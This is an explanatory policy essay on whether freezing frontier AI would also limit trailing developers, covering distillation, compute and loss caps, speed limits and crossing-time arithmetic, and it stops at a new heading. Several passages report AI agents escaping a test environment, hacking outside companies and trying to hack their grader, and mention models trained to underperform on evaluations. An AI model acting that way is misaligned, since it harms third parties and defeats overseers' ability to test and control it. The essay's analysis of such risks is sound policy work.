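# Whether Capping Frontier AI Also Caps What Trailing Developers Can Reach

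## The question and the terms it needs

In AI policy, "the frontier" means the most capable AI models at a given time and the few laboratories that build them. In 2026 those laboratories include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Trailing developers, who build less capable models, are a larger and more varied group that includes foreign laboratories, companies that publish their models for download, academics and volunteers. Some safety proposals would impose a frontier cap, a rule or agreement that stops the leading laboratories from building more capable models than they already have.

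If such a cap took effect today and held, would the best AI anyone could obtain in five or ten years still be today's AI? On the ceiling thesis it would, because a frontier cap also limits what trailing developers can ever reach. On the overtaking thesis, trailing developers would keep improving and eventually pass the frozen frontier, the capability level at which the cap stopped the leaders. The disagreement matters most to people who want to keep AI at tool level, where it helps people with tasks but does not carry out long, open-ended projects on its own. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, for instance, argued in *Close the gates* (2023) against training neural networks that are better than nearly everyone at a wide range of intellectual tasks. If trailing developers can pass the frozen frontier, capping only the leaders delays such systems but does not prevent them.

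The question became practical in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Most of the resulting proposals would slow progress rather than stop it, but they immediately met the worry about being overtaken. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Treasury's reply: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

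### Basic terms

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it does well on its training data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to figures cited in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model whose training passed 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. Narrow models can be very good at one task with very little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's total.

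Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lets developers reach a given capability with less training compute. By 2019, for example, better methods could match the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, with 97.7 per cent less compute. Costs in dollars also reflect cheaper chips. Pilz and colleagues report that training a classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021, a drop that combines both causes. The distinction matters because a government can withhold chips from trailing developers much more easily than it can withhold ideas they can read about or work out alone.

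An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. An early example is Meta's Llama 2, released for research and commercial use in July 2023. Anthropic noted in a July 2026 statement that nobody can withdraw weights once they are released. Open-weight models released before a cap begins will therefore stay in circulation, and other people can keep training them. These models are currently close to the frontier. Their lag is the time between the frontier reaching a capability and a trailing developer matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the lag at 93 days for the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026.

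Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger model. A developer might send a hundred thousand mathematics problems to a leading laboratory's chatbot, keep the worked solutions, and train a smaller model to reproduce them. This requires only ordinary customer access, not the stronger model's weights. Anthropic, which accuses Chinese competitors of doing this on an industrial scale, says distillation takes far less compute than training from scratch.

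### The ceiling thesis

A newsletter essay from the summer of 2026, *America First*, contains about as plain a version of the ceiling thesis as anyone has written. Its author starts from two claims that American AI executives and officials often make. One is that the United States cannot slow down without China's agreement, because China would overtake it. The other is that Chinese laboratories progress largely by imitating American models. If the claim about imitation is right, the author reasons, the claim about overtaking looks doubtful, and slowing American models might be enough to slow everyone: "No treaty required." In premise form, and for a full stop, the argument runs:

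1. Trailing developers advance by copying the leaders' models and ideas.
2. When the leaders stop, nothing new remains to copy.
3. So the capability that spreads to everyone else stops at the frozen frontier.

Capping frontier AI also caps what trailing developers can reach if they advance only by copying, but not if copying accounts for just most of their progress, since the rest would continue after the leaders stopped. *America First* calls its argument speculation and notes that Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques that American ones now use. It ends by asking for a missing statistic, the proportion of any non-American laboratory's release that derives from the public capabilities of American models.

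Anthropic's position gives the copying premise some support. Anthropic says distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but cannot make them equal or superior. In a separate paper on AI leadership in 2028, it argued that shutting off distillation and the evasion of chip export controls could lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. However, both statements describe a situation in which the leader keeps improving. If a laboratory stays three months behind that leader, the gap doesn't show whether it is incapable of going further alone or is imitating a better model because that is the easiest option.

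The premise that nothing new remains to copy is also open to doubt. Leading laboratories now publish little about their methods, and Pilz and colleagues observe that these methods spread mainly through leaks, parallel discovery and employees who change companies. A laboratory under a cap would still have unpublished results, and its staff could still leave. If some of those results had never gone into a finished model, a competitor who obtained them could get somewhat above the frozen level by copying alone.

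### The overtaking thesis

The rival argument is older than the 2026 proposals. In the pause debate of 2023, which Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarises, participants broadly agreed that a successful pause would ban models above some size, for example those using more training compute than GPT-4, and would leave smaller ones alone or put them under a regulator. Critics of such rules look at what happens underneath the threshold. A forum comment archived as *They are worried about competition from other nations, specifically from China* names Moore's Law (the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip), academic publishing and the open-source community as forces that would each make an extended pause harder to enforce as time went on. The same concern runs through *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), whose subject is the poor fit between rules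 written for large, trackable computing clusters and a world of small, decentralised and open-weight models. Set out in full, the argument has more parts than the ceiling thesis:

1. The compute needed to reach a fixed capability keeps falling.
2. It falls even when the leaders contribute nothing.
3. No rule caps the trailing developers' own compute.
4. The efficiency gains work at the scale of compute that trailing developers have.
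5. So trailing developers reach the frozen frontier and, given time, pass it.

Suppose the frozen model took 100 units of compute to train and a trailing developer has 10. Once better methods have cut the compute needed tenfold, the developer can match the frozen model. Once they have cut it twentyfold, the developer's 10 units can do what used to take 200, which is more than the leaders ever used.

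Pilz and colleagues describe these as two effects of one change. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance over time. In their model the leaders normally stay ahead because they apply the same improvements to much larger budgets. The exception is a task with a natural ceiling. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the leaders almost nothing to gain, and everyone else caught up. A frontier cap similarly limits the leading laboratories by law, but unlike a natural ceiling, it leaves the followers free to keep improving past that limit.

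A falling compute requirement shows that existing capabilities are becoming easier to reach, but not that trailing developers can go beyond them. Some of the methods that reduce the requirement may be useless for further progress. Distillation is the clearest case, since it can greatly reduce the compute needed to reproduce a strong model while offering little help in exceeding it. The overtaking thesis therefore depends on improvements that would also have helped the leaders had they been allowed to use them.

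### Where the arguments conflict

Only two of the premises contradict each other. If trailing developers advance solely by copying the leaders, their compute requirement cannot keep falling when the leaders contribute nothing. The remaining premises are compatible. A halt could leave nothing new to copy while academics kept inventing their own methods. The claims about uncapped compute and about gains at small scale concern matters that the ceiling thesis does not address. If either claim is false, trailing developers might stall below the frozen frontier, but the cause would be a lack of computing power and would have little to do with copying.

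Even the contradictory pair can both be partly true if read less strictly. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part (domestic compute, talent and data) and a part derived from the United States. The derived part includes distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage, returning staff, and the help that American models give Chinese researchers in their daily work. They ask what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down, which cannot be inferred from today's lag. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites analysts who likewise see distillation as only one reason China has narrowed the gap.

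Some items on the derived list would remain available under a cap. A frozen model that is still on sale can write code and suggest experiments for a trailing developer as well as it did before the cap, and smuggled chips would keep arriving. A developer can therefore depend heavily on the leaders without being limited to their level, because using a model as an assistant is different from imitating it.

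AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes a mixed view of this kind. It expects a US halt to slow China, which would have weaker models to distil and weaker algorithms to steal. It puts the present American lead at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need approximately a year to close it after a halt. Those figures imply that Chinese progress would continue at between a third and two thirds of its former pace, though they rest on judgement rather than measurement. If copying accounts for half of a trailing developer's speed, removing it roughly doubles the time the developer needs to reach the frozen frontier. A halt would impose a permanent ceiling only if the developer's own contribution to its progress were close to zero, or ran out before it reached the frontier.

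### Matching, passing and danger

Arguments about caps often conflate three outcomes that call for different responses. In the mildest, trailing developers match the frozen level and go no further. This adds no new capabilities, but many more people have the existing ones, some of them without the safeguards the leaders applied. Both theses predict this outcome, so a volunteer group or a Chinese company catching up with a stopped leader would not be evidence against the ceiling thesis.

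A trailing developer might instead slightly exceed the frozen level. That would refute the ceiling thesis, provided the new model were better across the board. Specialised models are poor evidence because, as Pilz and colleagues note, small models well below GPT-4 in general ability had already beaten it in niches such as finance and coding assistance. Slightly exceeding the frozen level need not be a disaster, either. AI Futures Project treats a US halt as reversible, so the American laboratories could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. In that case, the cap would end before anyone had gone far beyond it.

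Safety advocates fear that trailing developers will continue past the frozen level to dangerous capabilities, such as designing biological weapons or evading human control. Whether slightly exceeding the cap would lead there depends on how far below the danger it was set. This is hard to know in advance because, as Pilz and colleagues warn, capabilities can appear abruptly while measured performance improves smoothly. Their advice for handling such capabilities also assumes that the biggest spenders will encounter them first and can warn others and build defences before trailing developers catch up. If trailing developers had passed a frontier cap, a developer not bound by it would be the first to encounter a new danger, and the leaders would have no stronger model with which to prepare.

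## What a cap holds fixed, and whether that is tool level

What a frontier cap holds fixed determines how far below dangerous capability it is set and who could exceed it. A rule might specify which laboratories may train new models, how much computing anyone may use, how capable a model may be, how well it may predict text, or how fast the leaders may advance. Only a limit on capability would freeze the frontier in the strict sense, and most 2026 proposals would limit something else.

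### Limits on laboratories and on compute

The simplest rule applies only to named laboratories. The first of AI Futures Project's four options for the US government is a rule of this kind, a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by making the companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training. Engineers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply, and a company might stockpile training data to use after the ban ends. The ban would not apply to foreign laboratories, academics or volunteers.

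Internal models matter because the leaders have better systems than they sell. Charts Anthropic published in December 2026 include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. If a ban took effect today, it would freeze the frontier above anything a customer has used. Trailing developers can distil only the models on sale, so they could not reach that level by copying unless a stronger model was leaked, stolen or released.

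*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes two worldwide caps on compute, which would apply to every developer rather than to named companies. One limits the total number of operations that go into training a neural network, and the other limits the rate at which an AI system may compute once it is running. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce them because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. The caps would bind trailing developers too, at least those who need many of these chips. However, they fix only an input, so leading and trailing developers could both keep improving their methods. The best AI in the world would therefore keep getting better under the caps, and trailing developers would not get the chance to overtake a leader whose progress had stopped.

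A cap on training compute can still leave room for large gains in capability. Aguirre estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Anthropic's account in 机器之心. A worldwide cap at five times GPT-4's compute, or about 10²⁶ FLOP, would therefore have allowed most of them.

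Aguirre concedes in a footnote that a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long" if the most capable systems followed the trend in image recognition, where the computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, after five years a fixed amount of computation would achieve what once took almost a hundred times as much. The limit would then have to be lowered, and one draft treaty has thresholds that fall over time.

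### Limits on capability and on pretraining loss

A capability cap would forbid any model that scores above a set level. AI Futures Project suggests a measure like the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Companies could train a model to underperform when tested, though AI Futures Project thinks auditors with access to the model could usually catch this by training it briefly on the relevant tasks. A harder problem is that a score measures only what a model can do on the day of the test, with the software and computing time the tester gave it. The cap would also reach only developers whose models someone tests. Auditors inside an American company cannot examine a Chinese laboratory's unreleased models, or track an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded and altered it.

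Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using a more basic measurement. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average surprise in those predictions on text that the model has not seen:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

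Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40 per cent for the right token, and a loss of 0.76 to about 47 per cent.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that a language model's intelligence comes mostly from this process, and that other methods mainly harness it. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he puts GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99 and GPT-4's at about 0.91. He says a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes in full the passage proposing that developers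 commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached an agreed milestone.

Such a limit could take effect quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken nearly three years at the old rate but takes under five months at the new one.

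A loss limit leaves the later stages of training alone. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, makes this his leading objection: loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and he supports his case with the company's own index of general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on his post, gives these figures:

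| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also gives the scores for GPT-4o and o3, and attributes much of the 22-point difference to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* page provides a partial outside check on the Claude figures. It gives that model 141 on the public index and Anthropic's October 2024 model, known as 3.6, 133. The agreement is encouraging but loose because, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version of the index relies mostly on internal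 benchmarks and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

The OpenAI rows are the strongest evidence against a limit on loss alone. A rule against going below 0.90 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. But these models all come from 2024 and early 2025, when training models to reason at length was new, and some of the gain may have been a one-off. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, say it is unclear how far later training can go without better pretraining, but they find it plausible that later training alone could turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. Pachocki himself lists advances outside pretraining among the difficulties, and his wording allows other measurements.

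According to oaoage, Kaplan also objects that developers can shift the measured loss through how they set up training or format the test, and that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of gaming. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average loss per token without making the model any better.

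The proposal does not bind a trailing developer that has not joined. A trailing developer that joined would face no restriction until its own loss approached the limit, and it could use reinforcement learning freely before and after that point.

### Limits on speed

The best-known proposals of 2026 would slow frontier AI without holding it at a fixed level. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from AI company employees, calls for an international effort to build the tools for pacing but sets no limit. One signatory, the policy writer Dean Ball, describes a temporary slowdown "to a rate of progress that is still much faster than even today's rate", as quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

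Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants outside evaluators working inside each frontier company, then common safety standards and limits on the rate of advance among companies in democracies, and finally an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". It outlines legislation including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement. These rules would bind Chinese laboratories only if the international talks succeeded, though Amodei would keep the export controls that restrict their chip supply.

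In one version of a speed limit that AI Futures Project has worked out, companies would spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research that they must publish, which leaves 5 per cent for making models more capable. The group assumes that spillover from the safety research would advance capabilities by about as much again. The publication requirement is meant to remove the incentive to pass off capabilities research as safety research, since competitors could use the results. Those competitors would presumably include trailing developers abroad, who could read the publications without being bound by the rule.

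A rule of this kind depends on what counts as capabilities work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather include too much than too little, but they treat activities that need little computing as negligible. Small experiments and thinking would therefore continue, even at the restricted companies.

Another version would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. AI Futures Project considers it an advantage that the public would then have each new model before its maker could use it for research. But a trailing developer outside the rule could also buy access to the newest American model and use it for AI research months before the American company was allowed to.

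The group's preferred long-term option limits risk. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below a threshold such as 1 per cent a month. Companies could increase capability whenever their safety case was strong enough. The threshold is a compromise that takes account of the worry about being overtaken. In the group's illustrative numbers, a full-speed race carries a 75 per cent chance of AI takeover, and regulation that keeps the United States ahead of China reduces it only to about 40 per cent.

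Leaders keep advancing under any speed limit, and a trailing developer can overtake them only by advancing faster than the limit allows. A speed limit is therefore a weaker test of the ceiling thesis than a full stop would be.

### What counts as a tool

Aguirre defines the systems he wants to prevent by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full artificial general intelligence has all three at or above the level of top human experts, and superintelligence goes further. He would prohibit both until developers can show that such systems are safe and controllable.

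Systems that lack one of the three properties would still be allowed. A self-driving car qualifies because it is autonomous but narrow. A personal assistant may be general and autonomous if it is fairly weak, and a highly capable general system is acceptable if it is largely unable to act by itself. Aguirre would give the makers of these systems lighter legal liability, while anyone who built a system strong in all three would face strict liability and in some cases personal criminal liability. His definition of Tool AI also requires guaranteed human control in proportion to the system's power.

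His compute caps would not maintain that standard without liability and safety regulation. The caps are meant to prevent runaway progress to superintelligence, and he writes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent socially disruptive AGI unless it is quite low. On the essay's website, *Keep The Future Human*, he also predicts that companies under the caps would put their resources into making smaller systems better and more specialised.

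Whether today's large language models are tools depends on their autonomy, because they are general by design and surpassed human experts on some tests some time ago. A model that answers a hard chemistry question and then waits is still a tool, but the same weights may not be one when given a goal, a computer and permission to continue until the task is finished.

### How a released model keeps improving

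Further training is the most powerful way to change a released model. Developers who have the weights can set it problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming, and use reinforcement learning to strengthen the reasoning that led to correct ones, without changing the pretraining. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, Aguirre cites scores of 56 per cent for GPT-4o, 78 for o1 and 88 for o3, compared with an average of 70 for human experts. The table above shows almost the same pretraining loss for all three models. Some of the improvement comes from the extra computing that o1 and o3 use when answering, because the training teaches a model to use it well.

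Trailing developers can do this too. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. R1 scores 139 on Epoch AI's index, against 141 for the model OpenAI had released a month earlier. Aguirre notes that DeepSeek's disclosures showed no "special sauce" behind the method. But reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute for what it teaches. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that switching from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn from in an hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. A volunteer group with public weights and little compute will therefore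 not get as far as DeepSeek did.

Added software costs much less. A program around the model, usually called a scaffold, can let it search the web, run code, read the error message and try again, or have one copy check another's work, all without changing the model's weights. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) treats the difference software makes as large enough to need separate forecasts. According to Apollo Research's summary, it gives a conservative forecast for agents with basic software and another for agents with optimised scaffolds, tools and prompts, on benchmarks of programming, hacking and AI research. These forecasts do not measure how much software adds to any one model.

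More computing at run time raises capability further. A reasoning model can write out a long chain of thought before it answers, or make many attempts and choose among them. Aguirre estimates that o3 probably used between 10²¹ and 10²² operations on each question of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people solve in a minute or two at most. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws about to take effect were based on the assumption that progress would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to run-time computing. Aguirre's cap on running speed partly addresses this problem, but enforcing it on an open-weight model would mean controlling the chips of everyone who runs it.

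Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. The timing is consistent with these methods having caused the speedup, although compute and pretraining methods were changing in the same period.

Aguirre notes that people can remove the safety measures from openly released models relatively easily. An open-weight model therefore cannot meet his condition of guaranteed control for long, even if it was a well-behaved tool when it was released.

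### Where a cap would fall today

METR measures autonomy by the length of task that a model can finish. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same ones. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds 50% of the time. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models now reach up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

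Models are weaker at judgement, including deciding which projects are worth doing, than at carrying out a defined project. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

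Even so, public models already work as agents on jobs that take a skilled person days, so a cap imposed now would freeze the frontier above tool level. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in July were pursuing aims nobody had given them. Amodei describes them as acting like a devoted collective, attacking unrelated targets and trying to hack the program that graded them. A cap imposed in 2023 would have frozen the frontier at tool level because, by Amodei's account, the models of that time could not act as agents in any coherent way.

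Restoring tool level would mean taking capabilities back. A company could withdraw a closed model or restrict how long it may work unattended. Nobody can do that to open-weight models, and the best of them were 93 days behind the frontier at the start of December. If that lag also held for time horizons, 93 days would be a little less than one doubling, and the best open-weight model would have a horizon of around 15 hours. This estimate is rough, but it would have to be too high by a large factor for open-weight models to be at tool level.

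A ceiling above tool level may still be worth having. Aguirre grants that autonomous AI at the level of human experts might be manageable, since societies already more or less cope with many clever people who pursue their own ends. He is more afraid of the step from there to superintelligence, and a cap at today's level would still be below superintelligence. Amodei argues that a slowdown is more useful now than it would have been in 2023, because today's models are capable enough to show how alignment fails. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

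Larsen and colleagues warn that if a cap stops companies from using better methods but not from discovering them, the unused methods accumulate, and they can leak to other developers or produce a sudden jump when the cap ends. They still favour Pachocki's limit, because a later burst of progress does net harm only if it outweighs the time gained beforehand.

The level at which the frontier is capped also affects how long the cap limits trailing developers. Amodei attributes this year's acceleration mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. According to a November METR study mentioned by Newsroom America, AI may be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic. Trailing developers might gain less from this ability because they have less compute for experiments. But if the frontier were frozen now, they would still have agents that can do days of research work, rather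 than the chatbot they would have had after a freeze in 2023.

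## When a trailing developer passes a frozen leader

How long a frontier cap would hold back trailing developers depends on how far behind they start and how fast they keep improving after the leaders stop. Better methods and cheaper chips ordinarily help small developers without putting them ahead of the leaders. If the leaders are capped, small developers could pass them, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how soon.

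### Why the biggest spenders normally stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues treat the training of an AI model as two conversions, from money to computation and from computation to performance:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the sum a developer spends, b is the number of operations that sum buys, and p is the performance of the finished model, such as its accuracy on a test. As chips get cheaper, f_h gives more operations for the same sum, and as methods get better, f_a gives higher performance for the same number of operations. The same spending therefore produces a better model each year.

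On a graph with spending along the bottom and performance up the side, these improvements move the curve left and up. The leftward shift is the access effect (a given capability gets cheaper), and the upward shift is the performance effect (a given budget buys more). Researchers can measure either shift, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures both. The researchers looked for models that matched an earlier model's capability with less compute, and compared models from different dates whose training compute was within a factor of about 1.4 of the same reference level.

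The two effects go back to *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which studied methods that need less data rather than less compute. The paper found it only partly true that such methods erode the advantage of data-rich companies, because those companies can use them too, and an improvement that everyone shares leaves the ranking unchanged. The same argument applies to compute. At any given date, p rises with i, so whoever spends the most has the best model, however far the curve has moved.

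Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a "Capability X" and three developers. One spends heavily to lead, another has a moderate budget, and the third is an individual with very little money. After the first round of efficiency improvements, only the heavy spender can train a model with Capability X. The moderate spender can do so after the second round and the individual after the third, by which time the two larger developers have moved well beyond X.

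The illustration assumes that spending stays constant, that everyone shares the improvements equally, and that developers use only models they have trained themselves. Dropping the first two widens the lead, because AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest of them, and leading laboratories keep many of their methods secret. Dropping the third narrows it, because other people can use a released or stolen model without paying to train it.

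Staying in front seems to depend more on compute than on methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and attributes 80 to 90 per cent of frontier models' performance to training compute. In its data, the top model's compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the field made compute only 7.5 times as effective. The paper concludes that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to compute. Under a frontier cap, the leaders would keep that access but could not use it to build better models.

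### A ceiling for the leader alone

Large investors keep their advantage "absent a ceiling on absolute performance", as Pilz and colleagues put it. Some ceilings are technical. In an example from Tucker and colleagues, nobody can build a system that predicts a fair coin correctly more than half the time. Other ceilings are practical. A voice-controlled device that only needs to recognise a fixed list of commands gains nothing from understanding rarer words.

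A frontier cap limits only the leaders, unlike both kinds of ceiling, which apply to every developer. The leaders' performance stays at some level p* however much they spend, while a trailing developer's performance is still f_a(f_h(i)), which keeps rising. The biggest spender is no longer certain to have the best model, because the law forbids it from turning more money into more performance. A trailing developer passes the leaders as soon as its performance exceeds p*.

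Pilz and colleagues don't calculate when a trailing developer would pass a frozen leader, but they discuss a related case, a coordinated pause. If the pause had to be long, they expect the access effect to let more and more developers build dangerous models. Preventing this could require global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and they doubt that even those measures would give full control.

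### The crossing time

The following calculation is simple arithmetic on assumed inputs and does not come from Pilz and colleagues or any other published work. It is useful mainly for showing which inputs matter.

Effective training compute is the number of operations a developer uses, multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. A developer whose methods have become twice as efficient has twice the effective compute on the same chips. Four quantities then determine the crossing time:

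- R is the leader's advantage in effective training compute on the day it stops.
- c is the factor by which the trailing developer's own compute grows each year.
- a is the factor by which efficiency improved each year before the stop.
- s is the share of that improvement that ends when the leaders stop.

After the stop, the trailing developer's effective compute grows each year by a factor of c × a^(1−s). The leader's no longer grows at all. The trailing developer therefore draws level after T years, when

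(c × a^(1−s))^T = R

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for T gives

T = ln R / (ln c + (1 − s) ln a)

The share s applies to the logarithm of a because yearly gains multiply. If a is 6 and half the gain ends, efficiency still improves by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, each year. If nine-tenths of it ends, efficiency improves by about 20 per cent a year.

The table below sets a at 6, the estimate in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. An R of 10 is roughly China's position, since *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts American AI compute at about nine times the Chinese total. The comparison is loose, because a national total includes chips that serve customers and is a poor guide to any one training run. An R of 10,000 represents an academic group. A c of 1.4 represents compute growth on a fixed budget spent on chips whose performance per dollar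 doubles every two years, the trend Pilz and colleagues report for machine-learning chips. A c of 2.5 represents rapid expansion.

Years until a trailing developer draws level with a frozen leader (a = 6):

| Leader's advantage (R) | Yearly compute growth (c) | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 (none) | 1.3 | 2.6 | 13 | never |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
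| 10 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 1 (none) | 5.1 | 10 | 51 | never |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 7.4 | 18 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 8.4 | 10 |

The result is "never" only when s and c are both 1. The denominator is then zero, because the trailing developer's progress came entirely from the leaders' work. This case is the ceiling thesis, and it requires both conditions. A developer that invents nothing but expands its compute 2.5-fold a year passes the leader in about two and a half years by applying existing methods at a larger scale. A developer that gets no new chips but keeps a tenth of the efficiency gain takes 13 years.

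A 13-year delay might satisfy many supporters of a cap. Even a ten-year delay, with an R of 10 and no compute growth, would require about 87 per cent of the efficiency gain to stop when the leaders are frozen. If all of it stopped, the trailing developer's compute would still have to grow by less than 26 per cent a year. Falling chip prices alone would increase the compute that a fixed budget buys by more than that.

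The academic group starts a thousand times further behind than the developer with an R of 10, but its crossing times are only four times as long. This is because progress multiplies, so going from a ten-thousandth of the leader's effective compute to a thousandth takes as long as going from a tenth to parity. The final row warrants some scepticism, because growth of 2.5-fold a year multiplies compute by nearly 10,000 over ten years, and a group that achieved this would no longer be academic in the ordinary sense. With a fixed budget, the group takes between about four and 27 years to pass the leader, depending on how much of the field's progress stops when the leaders stop.

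The results also depend on the value of a, for which *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. With an R of 10, no compute growth and no loss of efficiency gains, the crossing time ranges from about seven months to about two years.

### If copying fades instead of stopping

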